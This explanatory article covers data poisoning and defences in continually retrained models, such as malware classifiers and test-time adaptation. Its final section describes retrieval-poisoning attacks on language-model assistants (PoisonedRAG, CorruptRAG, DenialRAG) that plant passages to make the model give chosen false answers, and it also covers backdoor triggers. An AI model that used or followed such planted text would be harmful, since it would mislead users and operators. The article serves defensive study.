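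Transcendent was easier to fool with large changes because the version tested measures a file's distance from the boundary between the two classes. A heavily altered file can be far over on the harmless side of that boundary without resembling any real harmless program. Transcendent may rank such a file as typical, while CADE would rank it as drifted.

Yang and colleagues also tested a clean-label backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs that the company will collect, so that the retrained classifier associates the trigger with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware. On BODMAS, 100 poisoned files were enough to get all the malware past the classifier.

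With a drift detector in place, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the attack's success rate. CADE's network must rebuild each file from its compressed form, so it has to keep the poisoned files distinguishable, and there is limited room for them near the centre of the harmless class. As more poisoned files arrive, the network learns to place files with the trigger farther out, where they look drifted. The same thing happened with Transcendent when it used CADE's network.

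The effect of poisoning more files depends on the size of the network. In a network that compressed each BODMAS file to 8 numbers, the average distance of triggered files from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files went from 100 to 1,000. In a network with 128 numbers, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. In both cases, the attacker used the smaller network as a stand-in. On AndroZoo, the corresponding distance rose even in the larger network, so an operator cannot tell without testing whether the distance will rise in a network of a given size.

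To isolate the effect of the poison, Yang and colleagues made the strong assumption that every file added to the training set for the update came from the attacker. A real company would also add genuine new files, which could weaken the trigger or change how the network uses its space. The poisoning results therefore help explain how such attacks succeed or fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often one would succeed against a real company.

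They also weaken the agencies' reason for expecting attacks to be abrupt, because an attacker facing a detector like CADE can do better with a smaller change or fewer poisoned files.

### What repeated updates can reveal

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when a model that keeps learning can recover from poisoning at all. They study methods that update a model on one batch of data at a time and penalise large moves away from the previous version. For a model with a single adjustable number w, the update after batch t is

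wₜ = the w that minimises [ loss on batch t + ½ · Hₜ · (w − wₜ₋₁)² ]

A large penalty Hₜ keeps the model close to its old version, and a penalty of zero lets it follow the new batch completely.

The paper describes attacks by three properties:

- *Frequency* is how many batches the attacker poisons. An attack is frequent if this number grows in proportion to the number of updates, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit however long the model runs.
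- *Size* is how much the attacker can change a batch. An attack is unbounded if this amount grows at least in proportion to the number of updates, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- *Pattern* is whether the changes push the data in some direction on average (shifted) or average out to zero (non-shifted).

The defender succeeds if the model's error shrinks towards zero as updates continue.

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
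|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Error shrinks if the defender checks consecutive updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error shrinks, and faster with an adjusted penalty |

The proof for frequent, shifted attacks is short. Suppose the pizzeria's average delivery really takes 30 minutes, the model starts with a guess of 20, and someone adds 3 minutes to every recorded time. Write Δ for the added amount, mₜ for the model's average error after update t, and cₜ for the weight, between 0 and 1, that the update leaves on the old model. Then

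mₜ − Δ = cₜ · (mₜ₋₁ − Δ)

Each update multiplies the gap between the error and Δ by cₜ. If the model keeps learning from new data, the gap disappears and the error settles at Δ, so the model predicts 33 minutes. If the pizzeria limits the influence of new data so much that the gap never disappears, the model also keeps part of its original 10-minute error, even without an attack.

The model should ignore false trip times and learn real ones, but the batches contain the same numbers whether an attacker adds 3 minutes to every time or a lower speed limit makes every trip 3 minutes longer. Hu and Duan otherwise assume a strong attacker who knows the current model and data, but this attack requires only the ability to alter every batch.

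Very large random noise defeats the defender for a different reason. Averaging over T batches reduces the variance of random errors to 1/T of its original value at best, so if the variance of the attacker's noise grows in proportion to T, the error never disappears.

### Checking two updates at a time

When attacks are rare, an operator might simply reject any update that moves the model a long way. But a large move has two possible causes. The latest batch may be poisoned, or a clean batch may be correcting a model that earlier poison had damaged. Hu and Duan therefore combine two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the effect of the older model. In the one-number case, with a constant weight c and with yₜ as the average of batch t, the score is the size of

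(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − c · (wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂) = (1 − c) · (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

The right-hand side depends only on the two latest batches. Suppose c is 0.5 and earlier poison has pushed the pizzeria's model to 40 minutes. Two clean batches averaging 30 minutes each bring it to 35 and then 32.5. The model moves by −5 and then −2.5, so the score is −2.5 − 0.5 · (−5) = 0, and the check accepts the correction. If an unpoisoned model at 30 minutes receives a clean batch averaging 30 and then a poisoned one averaging 40, it moves by 0 and then 5, so the score is 5 − 0.5 · 0 = 5.

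In larger models, matrices replace c. The system compares each score with the average of recent scores, and if the new one is much higher, it goes back to the model from two updates earlier. It discards both updates because the score does not show which batch was poisoned. Hu and Duan prove that with this check, the error is at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned batches and T is the number of updates.

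They tested the check on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 batches, and poisoned 10 random batches in each. The score peaked at the poisoned batches, and the check caught all ten in both collections. The agencies recommend monitoring accuracy to distinguish drift from poisoning, but on CIFAR-100 the model's accuracy stayed stable during the attacks and gave no clear sign of them.

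In the one-number version, the check misses an attacker who adds 3 minutes to every batch, because the difference between batches stays the same and the score stays at zero. A boiling-frog attacker who adds another half minute each time produces a score of only 0.25. But when the council lowers the speed limit, the score jumps as if someone had poisoned a batch. The check has the same weaknesses as the gradual-or-abrupt rule because it applies that rule to the model's updates.

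When attacks are frequent and their noise is bounded, discarding suspicious batches would leave almost no data to learn from. Hu and Duan instead treat every batch as possibly poisoned and adjust the penalty in the directions where noise would move the model most. They prove that this speeds up learning in a special case where those directions stay the same over time.

In the experiments, a method that mixes stored clean examples into each new batch did better than the ordinary penalty method when attacks were rare but worse when they were frequent.

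The guarantees apply only when the model is linear, the attacker changes only the labels, and the relation between inputs and correct answers is the same in every clean batch. This last condition rules out concept drift, so the theory cannot show that the check distinguishes concept drift from poisoning. The CIFAR-10 test used a non-linear model, so it is some evidence that the check also works beyond linear models.

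This simplicity does not weaken the impossibility result, because a method that fails in an easy case has no general guarantee in harder ones. However, the result concerns the worst case and covers only methods that learn from the batches with a penalty of this form. The proof does not account for additional evidence, such as trip times that a pizzeria measures itself.

### How many alarms are attacks

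Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 shift in 100 is an attack, and a detector flags 90% of attacks and 10% of natural shifts. Among 1,000 shifts there are 10 attacks, of which it flags 9, and 990 natural shifts, of which it flags 99. The share of alarms that are attacks is

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

The alarm is still useful, since a shift that triggers it has about an 8% chance of being an attack, compared with 1% for all shifts. Only one of the 892 shifts without an alarm is an attack. But a company that treated each alarm as proof of an attack would reject 11 genuine batches for every poisoned one.

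Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining attacks. If the detector caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to about 9%. If it instead flagged only 1% of natural shifts, the share would be about 48%. The share also depends heavily on how common attacks are, which few operators know. If 1 in 10 shifts were an attack, half of the original detector's alarms would be real.

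The 90% detection rate also depends on attackers behaving as they did in the test. If they slow down until the detector flags only 10% of attacks, the same rate as for natural shifts, an alarm no longer changes the probability of an attack, which stays at 1%.

### Evidence from outside the data

An operator can improve these odds with evidence that the attacker does not control. After the original detector's alarm, the odds that the shift is an attack are 1 to 11. If a second piece of evidence is 20 times as likely under an attack as under natural change, the odds become 20 to 11, a probability of about 65%. This calculation is valid only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first. Another statistical test on the same files would largely repeat what the alarm already showed.

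The source of a change is often the quickest thing to check. Suppose the share of files built with a certain installer rises from 5% to 8%, or 300 extra files a month. The malware company's provenance records show who submitted them. If they came from 200 long-standing customers soon after the installer's maker released a new version, the change is probably natural. If 280 of them came from nine accounts opened in the same week, staff should investigate. Neither pattern is conclusive, because an attacker can spread files over stolen accounts and an honest software firm may upload hundreds of files from one account.

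Independent labels show whether the relation between features and correct answers has changed. The company can have analysts label a random sample of the files built with the installer, without seeing the classifier's output. If many are malicious, the classifier needs to learn this whether or not anyone meant to mislead it. Even if all are harmless, the company cannot rule out clean-label poisoning.

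The company can then check who would gain if the model learned from the new data. It can add the installer to copies of 100 known malicious programs and compare how many are blocked by the current classifier and by a trial version trained on the disputed files. If the current classifier blocks 95 and the trial version only 40, malware authors would benefit from the update. Natural change could create the same weakness, and the company should not release the trial version in either case.

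The pizzeria's manager can use the same questions to find out whether trips have really slowed, which the recorded times alone cannot show. The manager can ask the council whether the speed limit has changed, and can time twenty trips with a separate clock. If those trips still average 30 minutes while the drivers' phones record 33, the records are wrong. A faulty app could be the cause, but if the pizzeria pays its drivers by the minute, the manager should also check whether someone has altered the times.

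## Retraining on new data without learning the attack

Even when an investigation doesn't establish whether a shift is natural, the operator still has to decide what the model should learn from the new data. The update schedule determines how much time the operator has to decide.

### Four update schedules

The malware company retrains its classifier every month. It could instead retrain only after a drift alarm, or use *online learning*, in which the model changes slightly after every labelled example. With *test-time adaptation*, a model adjusts itself to each batch of unlabelled inputs before making predictions on it.

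| Schedule | Who can influence an update | When it takes effect | Who can check it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Anyone whose files enter the window | At the next monthly release | Analysts and engineers |
| Retraining after an alarm | The same people, plus anyone who can set off or avoid the alarm | Soon after the alarm | The same staff, often in a hurry |
| Online learning | Anyone who supplies an example or affects its label | From the next input on | Automatic filters |
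| Test-time adaptation | Anyone with an input in the batch | Within the same batch | Automatic filters |

Retraining after an alarm gives attackers some control over the timing. An attacker who has just submitted poisoned files can set off the alarm with a burst of unusual files, while one who benefits from an outdated model can keep changes small enough to avoid it. Retraining on a fixed date removes both options, although an attacker can plan around the date.

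Retraining more often keeps a model more current, but even online learning has to wait for labels. If analysts take three weeks to label a file, an online model learns from it after three weeks, and a monthly schedule adds about two weeks to that on average. Test-time adaptation avoids this delay because it needs no labels, but it learns from data that nobody has reviewed.

### Labels that the model assigns itself

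Monthly retraining has the same weakness if the company uses the classifier's own verdicts as labels for the 9,500 files that no analyst checks. This method is called *pseudo-labelling*. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes how it failed in DroidEvolver, an earlier Android malware detector that had seemed to work. A later study with a realistic mix of harmless and malicious apps found that the detector reinforced its own mistakes until its performance dropped sharply.

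ADAPT accepts the model's label only if the model is confident enough, and it sets a separate threshold for each class. Every month, it moves each threshold τ towards μ, the model's average confidence in its verdicts for that class:

τ_new = λ · μ + (1 − λ) · τ_old

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the threshold moves. In one Android test, the best starting thresholds were between 0.96 and 0.98 for "harmless" and between 0.63 and 0.70 for "malicious". Malware changes faster than ordinary apps, so the model's confidence is lower for malware, and a high threshold would exclude the new malware that is most useful for retraining. The low threshold also lets in more harmless apps mislabeled "malicious", especially after about four years.

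The benefit varies by dataset. Alam and colleagues compared F1 scores out of 100. On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, a model without updates scored 44.9, one with ADAPT scored 57.1, and one retrained with the true label of every app scored 68.3. On a set of Windows files, the model without updates scored 92.3, the one with ADAPT 93.5, and the one retrained with true labels 93.1. ADAPT probably scored highest there because it also trains on altered and blended copies of files, which the true-label version did not use.

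A few human labels helped more. In a separately tuned test on the same Android apps, the model scored 62.5 when people labelled 50 randomly chosen apps a month and 81.3 when they labelled the 50 with its least confident predictions. Adding ADAPT raised this only to 81.7.

Alam and colleagues describe defending such a system against targeted poisoning as an open problem. The moving threshold may be a weak point. Suppose the malware company's classifier labels 9,000 files harmless with an average confidence of 0.97, which is also the current threshold. An attacker then submits 1,000 odd files that the classifier labels harmless with a confidence of 0.55. The average falls to about 0.93 and, with λ at 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.95. Malware that the classifier labels harmless with a confidence of 0.96 would now enter the training data under that label.

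### The ingestion experiment of May 2026

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) measured how mislabelled malware affects a classifier update. They took 12,500 Windows files from a much larger collection. They used 40% of the files to train the defender's classifier, 20% as the defender's incoming feed, 20% to train a filter, and the remaining 20% to test the results.

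The researchers simulated an attacker who knew how the defender turned files into features but had no access to the defender's private training data, so they trained a stand-in classifier on public data. To disguise malware without breaking it, they added material from harmless programs, either entries in the import table, which lists the outside functions a program uses, or whole sections, which are blocks of code or data. They then put the disguised files into the defender's training data with the label "harmless".

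In the table, recall is the share of malware that the retrained classifier detects, and the threshold is the score above which it labels a file malicious. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Additions to each poisoned file | Poison in the data | Recall | False-positive rate | ROC AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
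| No poisoning | 0% | 0.947 | 0.032 | 0.992 | 0.597 |
| 2 import-table | 2.85% | 0.860 | 0.009 | 0.992 | 0.794 |
| 2 section | 5.81% | 0.934 | 0.021 | 0.993 | 0.674 |
| 2 of each | 5.24% | 0.935 | 0.021 | 0.993 | 0.678 |
| 5 of each | 6.68% | 0.930 | 0.019 | 0.992 | 0.701 |
| 8 of each | 6.73% | 0.931 | 0.020 | 0.992 | 0.700 |

The lightest disguise caused the most damage with the least poisoned data. Dolejš and colleagues suggest this is because lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between the classes. When they labeled the disguised files correctly, performance stayed stable, though they give no figures for this. The wrong labels therefore seem to have caused the damage.

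Much of the lost recall may come from the higher threshold. Out of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, the original classifier misses 53 malicious files and raises 32 false alarms. After the most damaging attack, it misses 140 and raises 9 false alarms. Raising any classifier's threshold leads to more misses and fewer false alarms, even without poisoning. ROC AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918, so the poisoned classifier still ranked files almost as well as before. Across the five attacks, recall was also lowest where the threshold was highest.

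The exact share is unknown. To measure it, one would set both classifiers to the same false-positive rate, such as 3.2%, and compare their recall. If the poisoned one then caught close to 94.7% of malware, nearly all the loss would be due to the threshold. ROC AUC alone is not enough to show this because it averages over all thresholds, so a loss in the narrow range an operator uses may barely change it.

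The poison may have pushed the threshold up, because the defender aimed for few false positives. Suppose 1,000 training files are labeled "harmless", 30 of them are really malware, and the defender allows five false positives per 1,000. If the classifier correctly scores the 30 files as malicious, they count as false positives, and the software raises the threshold until most of them pass.

An operator that accepts the new threshold does suffer the loss, but repairing it may take little work. The malware company can choose its threshold using only files that analysts have checked. It can also have analysts check files that are labelled "harmless" but score as malicious, since the mislabelled files should be among them.

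Mislabelled malware can also enter the data without an attacker if a company trains on its own classifier's verdicts. The attacker's stand-in model classified 32.6% of the lightly disguised programs as harmless, but the disguise had changed the verdict for only 2.9% of the programs. The model would have classified the rest of that 32.6% as harmless even without the disguise.

As a defence, Dolejš and colleagues trained three models: one examines a file's bytes, another its text and libraries, and the third its structure. A file enters the training data only if all three agree. When the poisoned files had eight additions of each kind, this filter stopped 95.6% of them, and the structural model alone stopped 94.2%. However, that attack had lowered recall only to 0.931. The lighter attack had lowered it to 0.860, and the 95.6% does not apply to that attack, although the researchers say the structural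 model detects import-table changes well.

The filter kept 84.5% of the clean data. At the malware company, it would reject about 1,550 legitimate submissions out of 10,000 each month, and analysts can review only 500. If the company discards the rest, it probably loses many of the newest programs, because models trained on older files are more likely to disagree about them. The experiment covered a single update, so it does not show how such losses or repeated poisoning would add up over a year.

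### Learning from every example

An online learner updates as data arrives, so a monthly review would come too late. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five such learners on network traffic from internet-connected devices, flipping the labels of some or all training examples. With 40% of labels flipped, the accuracy of one learner, Leveraging Bagging, fell from 0.898 to 0.191.

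Two other learners kept an accuracy of 0.942 after the same attack, probably because they had learned little that an attack could spoil. All their scores match those of a model that always gives the more common answer, if that answer is right for 94.2% of the test examples. When the attack flipped every label, their accuracy was 0.058, which is what a model would score by always giving the other answer.

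Nwokoye and colleagues warn that poisoned examples could set off false drift alarms and make a learner discard what it has learned. Their experiment does not settle whether this happens. No alarm during the label-flipping attacks coincided with a flipped example. But one condition flipped every training example, so any alarm during training should have coincided with one. In one test that added random noise to the inputs instead, one of 24 alarms coincided with an altered example.

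The study also tested a defence that adds an altered example for each one the learner receives. With this defence, Leveraging Bagging reached an accuracy of 0.906 when every label was flipped, but only 0.112 when there was no attack. This suggests that the defence can do harm, but the study used one dataset without repeated runs, so the result is a poor estimate of how much damage to expect elsewhere.

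An operator can limit the damage by keeping a copy of the model that is retrained less often. For example, the company could let an online model learn all day but use it only to decide which files analysts should open first, while a copy retrained monthly decides what to block.

### Adaptation during use

Test-time adaptation helps when inputs change faster than anyone can label them, as when fog blurs a camera's pictures. Many methods rely on *batch normalisation*, a step inside the network that rescales each internal value z using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the current batch:

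z_new = (z − μ) / σ

The rescaling makes each answer depend on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose 19 ordinary pictures have an average value of 2, and an attacker adds one with a value of 22. The batch average rises from 2 to 3, so an ordinary picture with a value of 2.5 goes from above average to below average, even though the attacker didn't change that picture.

Many methods also update some of the model's parameters after each batch, usually to make its answers more confident. These updates carry the attacker's influence into later batches.

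Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated such an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial blur, noise and similar faults. When 5% of the pictures in a batch were malicious, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time in making the model give a chosen wrong answer for a picture the attacker had not altered. The attacker knew the model's current state and could see the other pictures in the batch, as an insider might.

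In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) considered these assumptions too generous to the attacker. Their attacker knew only the original model, could not see other users' inputs, and had to mix poisoned inputs into the normal stream. To follow the model as it changed, the attacker trained a local copy on the service's answers to the attacker's own queries.

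On CIFAR10-C, a set of small pictures with similar faults, the model got 44% of ordinary users' pictures wrong without adaptation. TENT, a simple adaptation method, reduced this to 20%, but an attack raised it to 74%, so the operator would have been better off not adapting.

Ignoring uncertain inputs gave only partial protection. The error of EATA, a method that does this, rose from 18% without an attack to 45% when the attacker sent inputs that the model classified confidently but wrongly.

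Two more advanced methods, CoTTA and ROID, held up better. In every attack on CIFAR10-C their error stayed at or below 21%. Both keep a slow-moving average of the model:

average_new = a · average_old + (1 − a) · latest model

When a is 0.99, one poisoned update has only 1% of its full effect on the average. On ImageNet-C, the strongest attacks still raised the error of both methods by about ten percentage points. Under these attacks, CoTTA got 72% of the pictures wrong, compared with 82% without adaptation.

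A later attack, described in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* by Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), is harder to notice. The attacker wants the model to misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a sticker on an object in front of a camera. The attacker sends slightly altered pictures to the service, and the model learns the backdoor while adapting to them, so nobody has to tamper with its training.

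The attack succeeded about 90% of the time in many tests, with rates from 67% to 97%. The mix of answers stayed close to normal, so a monitor that counts how often the model gives each answer would probably miss the attack. The evidence for stealth is weaker on two other measures, the model's confidence and its consistency, where the attack did about as well as a version not designed to hide.

Filters that drop uncertain inputs failed because the malicious pictures produced more confident answers than ordinary ones. *MedBN* (2024) replaces the mean in batch normalisation with the median, which a single extreme value barely changes, but Nguyen and Nguyen's attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. The averaging in CoTTA cut the success rate to about 13%, but blurring, cropping or flipping the malicious pictures raised it to about 41%. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust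 Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes another defence that an operator can wrap around existing methods.

The safest remedy is to stop one customer's inputs from affecting another's answers. Methods that adapt to one input at a time do this, but Wu and colleagues say these methods usually perform worse. An operator could also adapt the model separately for each customer, so that attackers mostly affect their own answers. This suits a service with large customers but works poorly for one whose customers each send a few pictures a day.

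### Letting each month vote

Monthly retraining leaves time for a different kind of protection, which limits how long an attack can influence the model. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that counting poisoned examples is a poor way to describe an attacker who can easily post more. They describe an attack by its dates instead:

earliness = last month of collection − month of the first poisoned example + 1

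duration = month of the last poisoned example − month of the first + 1

If someone poisons data in February and March and collection ends in December, the attack has an earliness of 11 months and a duration of two. The attacker can add or remove any number of examples in those months but cannot give them false dates. The malware company meets this condition if it uses the arrival times in its signed record. Dates supplied by customers or stored inside files would not be reliable.

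Their defence, *temporal aggregation*, trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose the company has 12 such models and they vote 9 to 3 that a file is malicious. Each poisoned month can corrupt one model, so in the worst case two poisoned months flip two of the nine votes, and "malicious" still wins 7 to 5. A third can force a 6 to 6 tie.

Wang and Feizi settle ties by picking the label with the lower number. If the company numbers "harmless" as 0 and "malicious" as 1, a tie lets malware through. The company should instead label tied files "malicious" or send them to an analyst.

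The company can calculate this protection for every file from the votes alone. Let r be the number of models an attack could have reached. The result is safe if

votes for the winner from other models > votes for the rival from other models + r

An attack can reach more models when each model is trained on several months of data. If each model is trained on three months, an attack lasting two months can reach 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 models, enough to turn a vote of 9 to 3 into 5 to 7.

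With a limit on earliness, the verdict's safety depends on which models disagree. If the three dissenting votes come from the models for the three latest months, an attack that began within the last five months can change only two more votes. That leaves a vote of 7 to 5 at worst, so the verdict is safe against an earliness of five months, not just two.

The guarantee covers only the effect of poisoning. If nine clean models wrongly call a file harmless, it protects that mistake too.

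Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 71 months, predicting which section of the site each headline came from. With 24 one-month models, a sizable share of predictions was provably safe from attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these figures from the votes of models trained on clean data, without simulating an attack.

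Voting makes the system slower to learn. If a new malware family appears in January and only models trained on it recognise it, the company needs seven months of examples before a majority of the 12 models can do so. The same delay protects the system against a two-month attack. Each model also trains on only 10,000 files, 500 of them labelled by analysts, instead of 120,000 files with 6,000 labels.

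In the headline test, the effect of adding older training data varied widely between news sections. A single model trained on the latest month classified 59% of world news headlines correctly, while one trained on the latest 12 months classified only 26% correctly. For travel headlines, the longer period raised accuracy from 52% to 62%. Over all sections, the difference was less than one percentage point. Voting by old models would therefore suit travel better than world news. An operator can run the same comparison on its own categories before choosing how many months of models to include in the vote.

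The company could use voting for most files and add fast, narrow rules for new threats, such as a list of hashes of files that analysts have found to be malicious. A wrong entry blocks only one file and does not change the model. Voting needs little extra computing, because the company trains only one new model a month and the voting models can share most of their calculations.

Temporal aggregation does not protect against an attacker who poisons some data every month, because all 12 models then train on poisoned data. This fits Hu and Duan's proof that no guarantee is possible against frequent attacks that push in one direction.

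### Waiting periods and limits on each source

A *quarantine period* keeps new data out of training for a fixed time after it arrives. Suppose the company waits 60 days and an attacker starts submitting files on 1 March. If staff discover the attack on 20 April, they can remove all the attacker's files before the model trains on any of them, but if they discover it on 20 May, an update may already include files from the first three weeks of March.

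Quarantine therefore works only if someone discovers the attack in time, whereas voting protects against a short attack that nobody notices. The two combine well. Wang and Feizi point out that detection methods have more data when an attack needs longer to succeed. Antivirus companies may also correct early mistakes in the labels during the wait.

Under quarantine, the model never learns from data less than 60 days old. The company can reduce this delay by exempting the 500 files that analysts check each month. Files with correct labels can still carry a backdoor, so the exemption should not cover sources already under suspicion.

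Capping each source limits how much one supplier can contribute. If the company accepts at most 100 files per account each month, someone who submits 2,000 files from one account gets only 100 into training. However, Wang and Feizi warn that one attacker can pose as many users. With nine accounts, the same person can get in 900 files. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the company can tell which accounts belong to the same person. The company could apply a single cap to accounts that share a payment method or opened on the same day.

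A cap should be a fixed number of files rather than a percentage. A 1% limit allows 100 files in a dataset of 10,000 but 10,000 in a dataset of a million, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant however much clean text surrounds them. Even 100 files may be too many, since that number was enough to plant a backdoor in a malware classifier in experiments by Yang and colleagues. A monthly cap of 100 would also let one account place 1,200 files in the 12-month window, so the company should apply the cap to the whole window.

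A strict cap of 100 files a month would discard 2,900 of the 3,000 useful files that a threat feed supplies. The company can instead keep all the files and give each a weight of 1/30 in training, so that together they count as 100. This preserves the variety in the feed, but the model still learns slowly about any threat that only this feed reports. A backdoor may also survive the lower weight, so the company would have to test whether weighting protects the model as well as discarding the extra files does.

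### Training on the model's own output

A classifier that labels its own training data still receives new files from outside, but a generative model can also produce the examples it is trained on, for instance when people post a chatbot's answers online and a crawler collects them to train the next version. Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare cases disappear first, because a limited sample often misses them and the next model never learns them. Over further generations, the output becomes less varied.

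A simple case shows why. Suppose each model estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from n values that the previous model generated, using the standard maximum-likelihood estimate. On average, the variance after t generations is

variance_t = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · variance_0

With 100 values per generation, half of the variance is gone after about 69 generations, although no single step looks harmful. Shumailov and colleagues also trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before. The models got worse over the generations, but only slightly when 10% of the original data was kept.

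In reply, Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the usual experiment is unrealistic because it throws away the old data at each step. They compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a linear model where each generation contributes equally many examples, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to t. If the data accumulates, the error is at most the first generation's error times

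1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²

This sum never exceeds about 1.65, however many generations follow. They saw the same contrast in experiments with language and image models.

Later work narrows this reassurance. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, found in a theoretical model that if even a small fixed share of the training data is synthetic, adding more data may stop improving the result. This does not contradict the limit of 1.65, which concerns growth over generations. *Collapse or Thrive?*, by Joshua Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, tested a case closer to regular retraining, in which real and generated data accumulated but each new model learned from a fixed-size sample. Performance worsened slowly instead of collapsing.

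A fixed-size retraining window also removes old data completely. If a chatbot company trains only on the last 12 months of web text, then a year after chatbots appear, none of its training text will predate them. The company can keep a permanent reserve of human-written text and record which text its own model produced so it can exclude it. ADAPT similarly includes the original labelled files in every update.

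Poisoned data that enters a permanent reserve stays in every later version, and concept drift can make the reserve's labels wrong. The malware company could have analysts recheck a random sample of its reserve each year and correct or remove examples whose labels are no longer right.

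## Retrieved documents, memory and user feedback in language-model systems

Suppose the malware company also runs a support assistant built on another firm's language model. The assistant answers questions using a retrieval store of the company's manuals and posts from its public customer forum, and it remembers facts about each customer between conversations. The company never changes the model's parameters, but a new forum post can change the assistant's answers the same day.

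### How text reaches an answer

Before the assistant can use a document, software has to index it. The software splits the document into passages and turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a customer asks a question, the software does the same with the question and compares it with every passage. One common score multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

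similarity = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

If each list had only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against a manual page at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 against a price list at (1, 0). The software puts the highest-scoring passages, often five, into the *prompt*, the text the model reads before it answers.

After the conversation, the model or a separate program saves facts that seem worth keeping, such as the customer's operating system. Later the software searches these memories much as it searches documents.

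| Step | Who can influence it | Main check in a simple system |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Staff, and any customer who posts on the forum | Whether the file is readable |
| Retrieval | The customer who asks, and whoever worded the passages | Similarity to the question |
| Answering | Anyone whose passage is in the prompt | The model's own judgement |
| Saving to memory | The customer, and the author of anything the assistant read | Whether the fact seems useful |
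| Later conversations | Whoever shaped a saved memory | Similarity to the new request |

Two of the five checks measure only similarity. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval systems rank documents by relevance, not trustworthiness, so a false document that is relevant enough will rank above genuine ones.

### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

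*Retrieval poisoning* means planting text in a retrieval store so that the system gives an answer the attacker has chosen. The software must retrieve the text, and the model must then follow it:

P(success) = P(text retrieved) × P(chosen answer | text retrieved)

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. The first part was the target question, because no other text resembles it more closely. The second was a short false passage, written by a language model, that supported the wrong answer. One example claimed that Tim Cook had become chief executive of OpenAI.

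The attacker could not read the store or query the answering model, but knew the exact question in advance and could plant five texts in the store for it. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack succeeded for 97% of 100 questions on a store of 2.7 million texts, 99% on a store of 5.2 million and 91% on one of 8.8 million.

Tests of each part alone show why the attack used both. On the smallest store, the software always retrieved copies of the bare question, but they produced the wrong answer for only 3% of questions. False passages without the question in front filled about half of the places in the prompt and produced the wrong answer for 69%. On the 5.2-million-text store, the false passages succeeded every time without the question, because they already resembled it closely enough to be retrieved.

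The prompt had room for five texts, so the planted ones displaced nearly all the genuine evidence. An attacker who can edit only one paragraph of a company wiki may be unable to plant that many texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore describes CorruptRAG, an attack limited to one planted text per question.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five such single-text attacks on newer models. They used 100 questions from each of the three collections used by Zou and colleagues, choosing only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. One version of CorruptRAG presents the right answer as outdated. A "direct" attack works more like an instruction to give the wrong answer. Their own attack, DenialRAG, names the right answer and explains why it is supposedly a mistake, in a passage of at most 100 words. For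 example, for a television season with 23 episodes, the planted passage gives 24 and blames the lower figure on old summaries that counted a two-part finale once.

The table gives success rates without any defence, from the lowest to the highest of the three collections.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG | Direct | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 91–99% | 62–77% |
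| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 53–57% | 31–44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% | 34–43% | 48–60% |

One planted text can therefore still mislead recent models, but the most effective wording varies by model. An operator who tests a new model against only one attack could easily underestimate the risk.

These figures are inflated because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response. For example, "some sources claim 24, but the season has 23 episodes" would count. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured this effect in an older open model, Llama-3-8B. With one planted passage per question, 60 of 100 responses contained the wrong answer, but a second language model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about nine more.

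Zou and colleagues had checked the same counting rule by hand and found that it came close to human judgement. The number of planted texts could explain why the two findings differ. A model given five false passages and little else tends to repeat them, while one also given genuine passages can mention the false claim and reject it.

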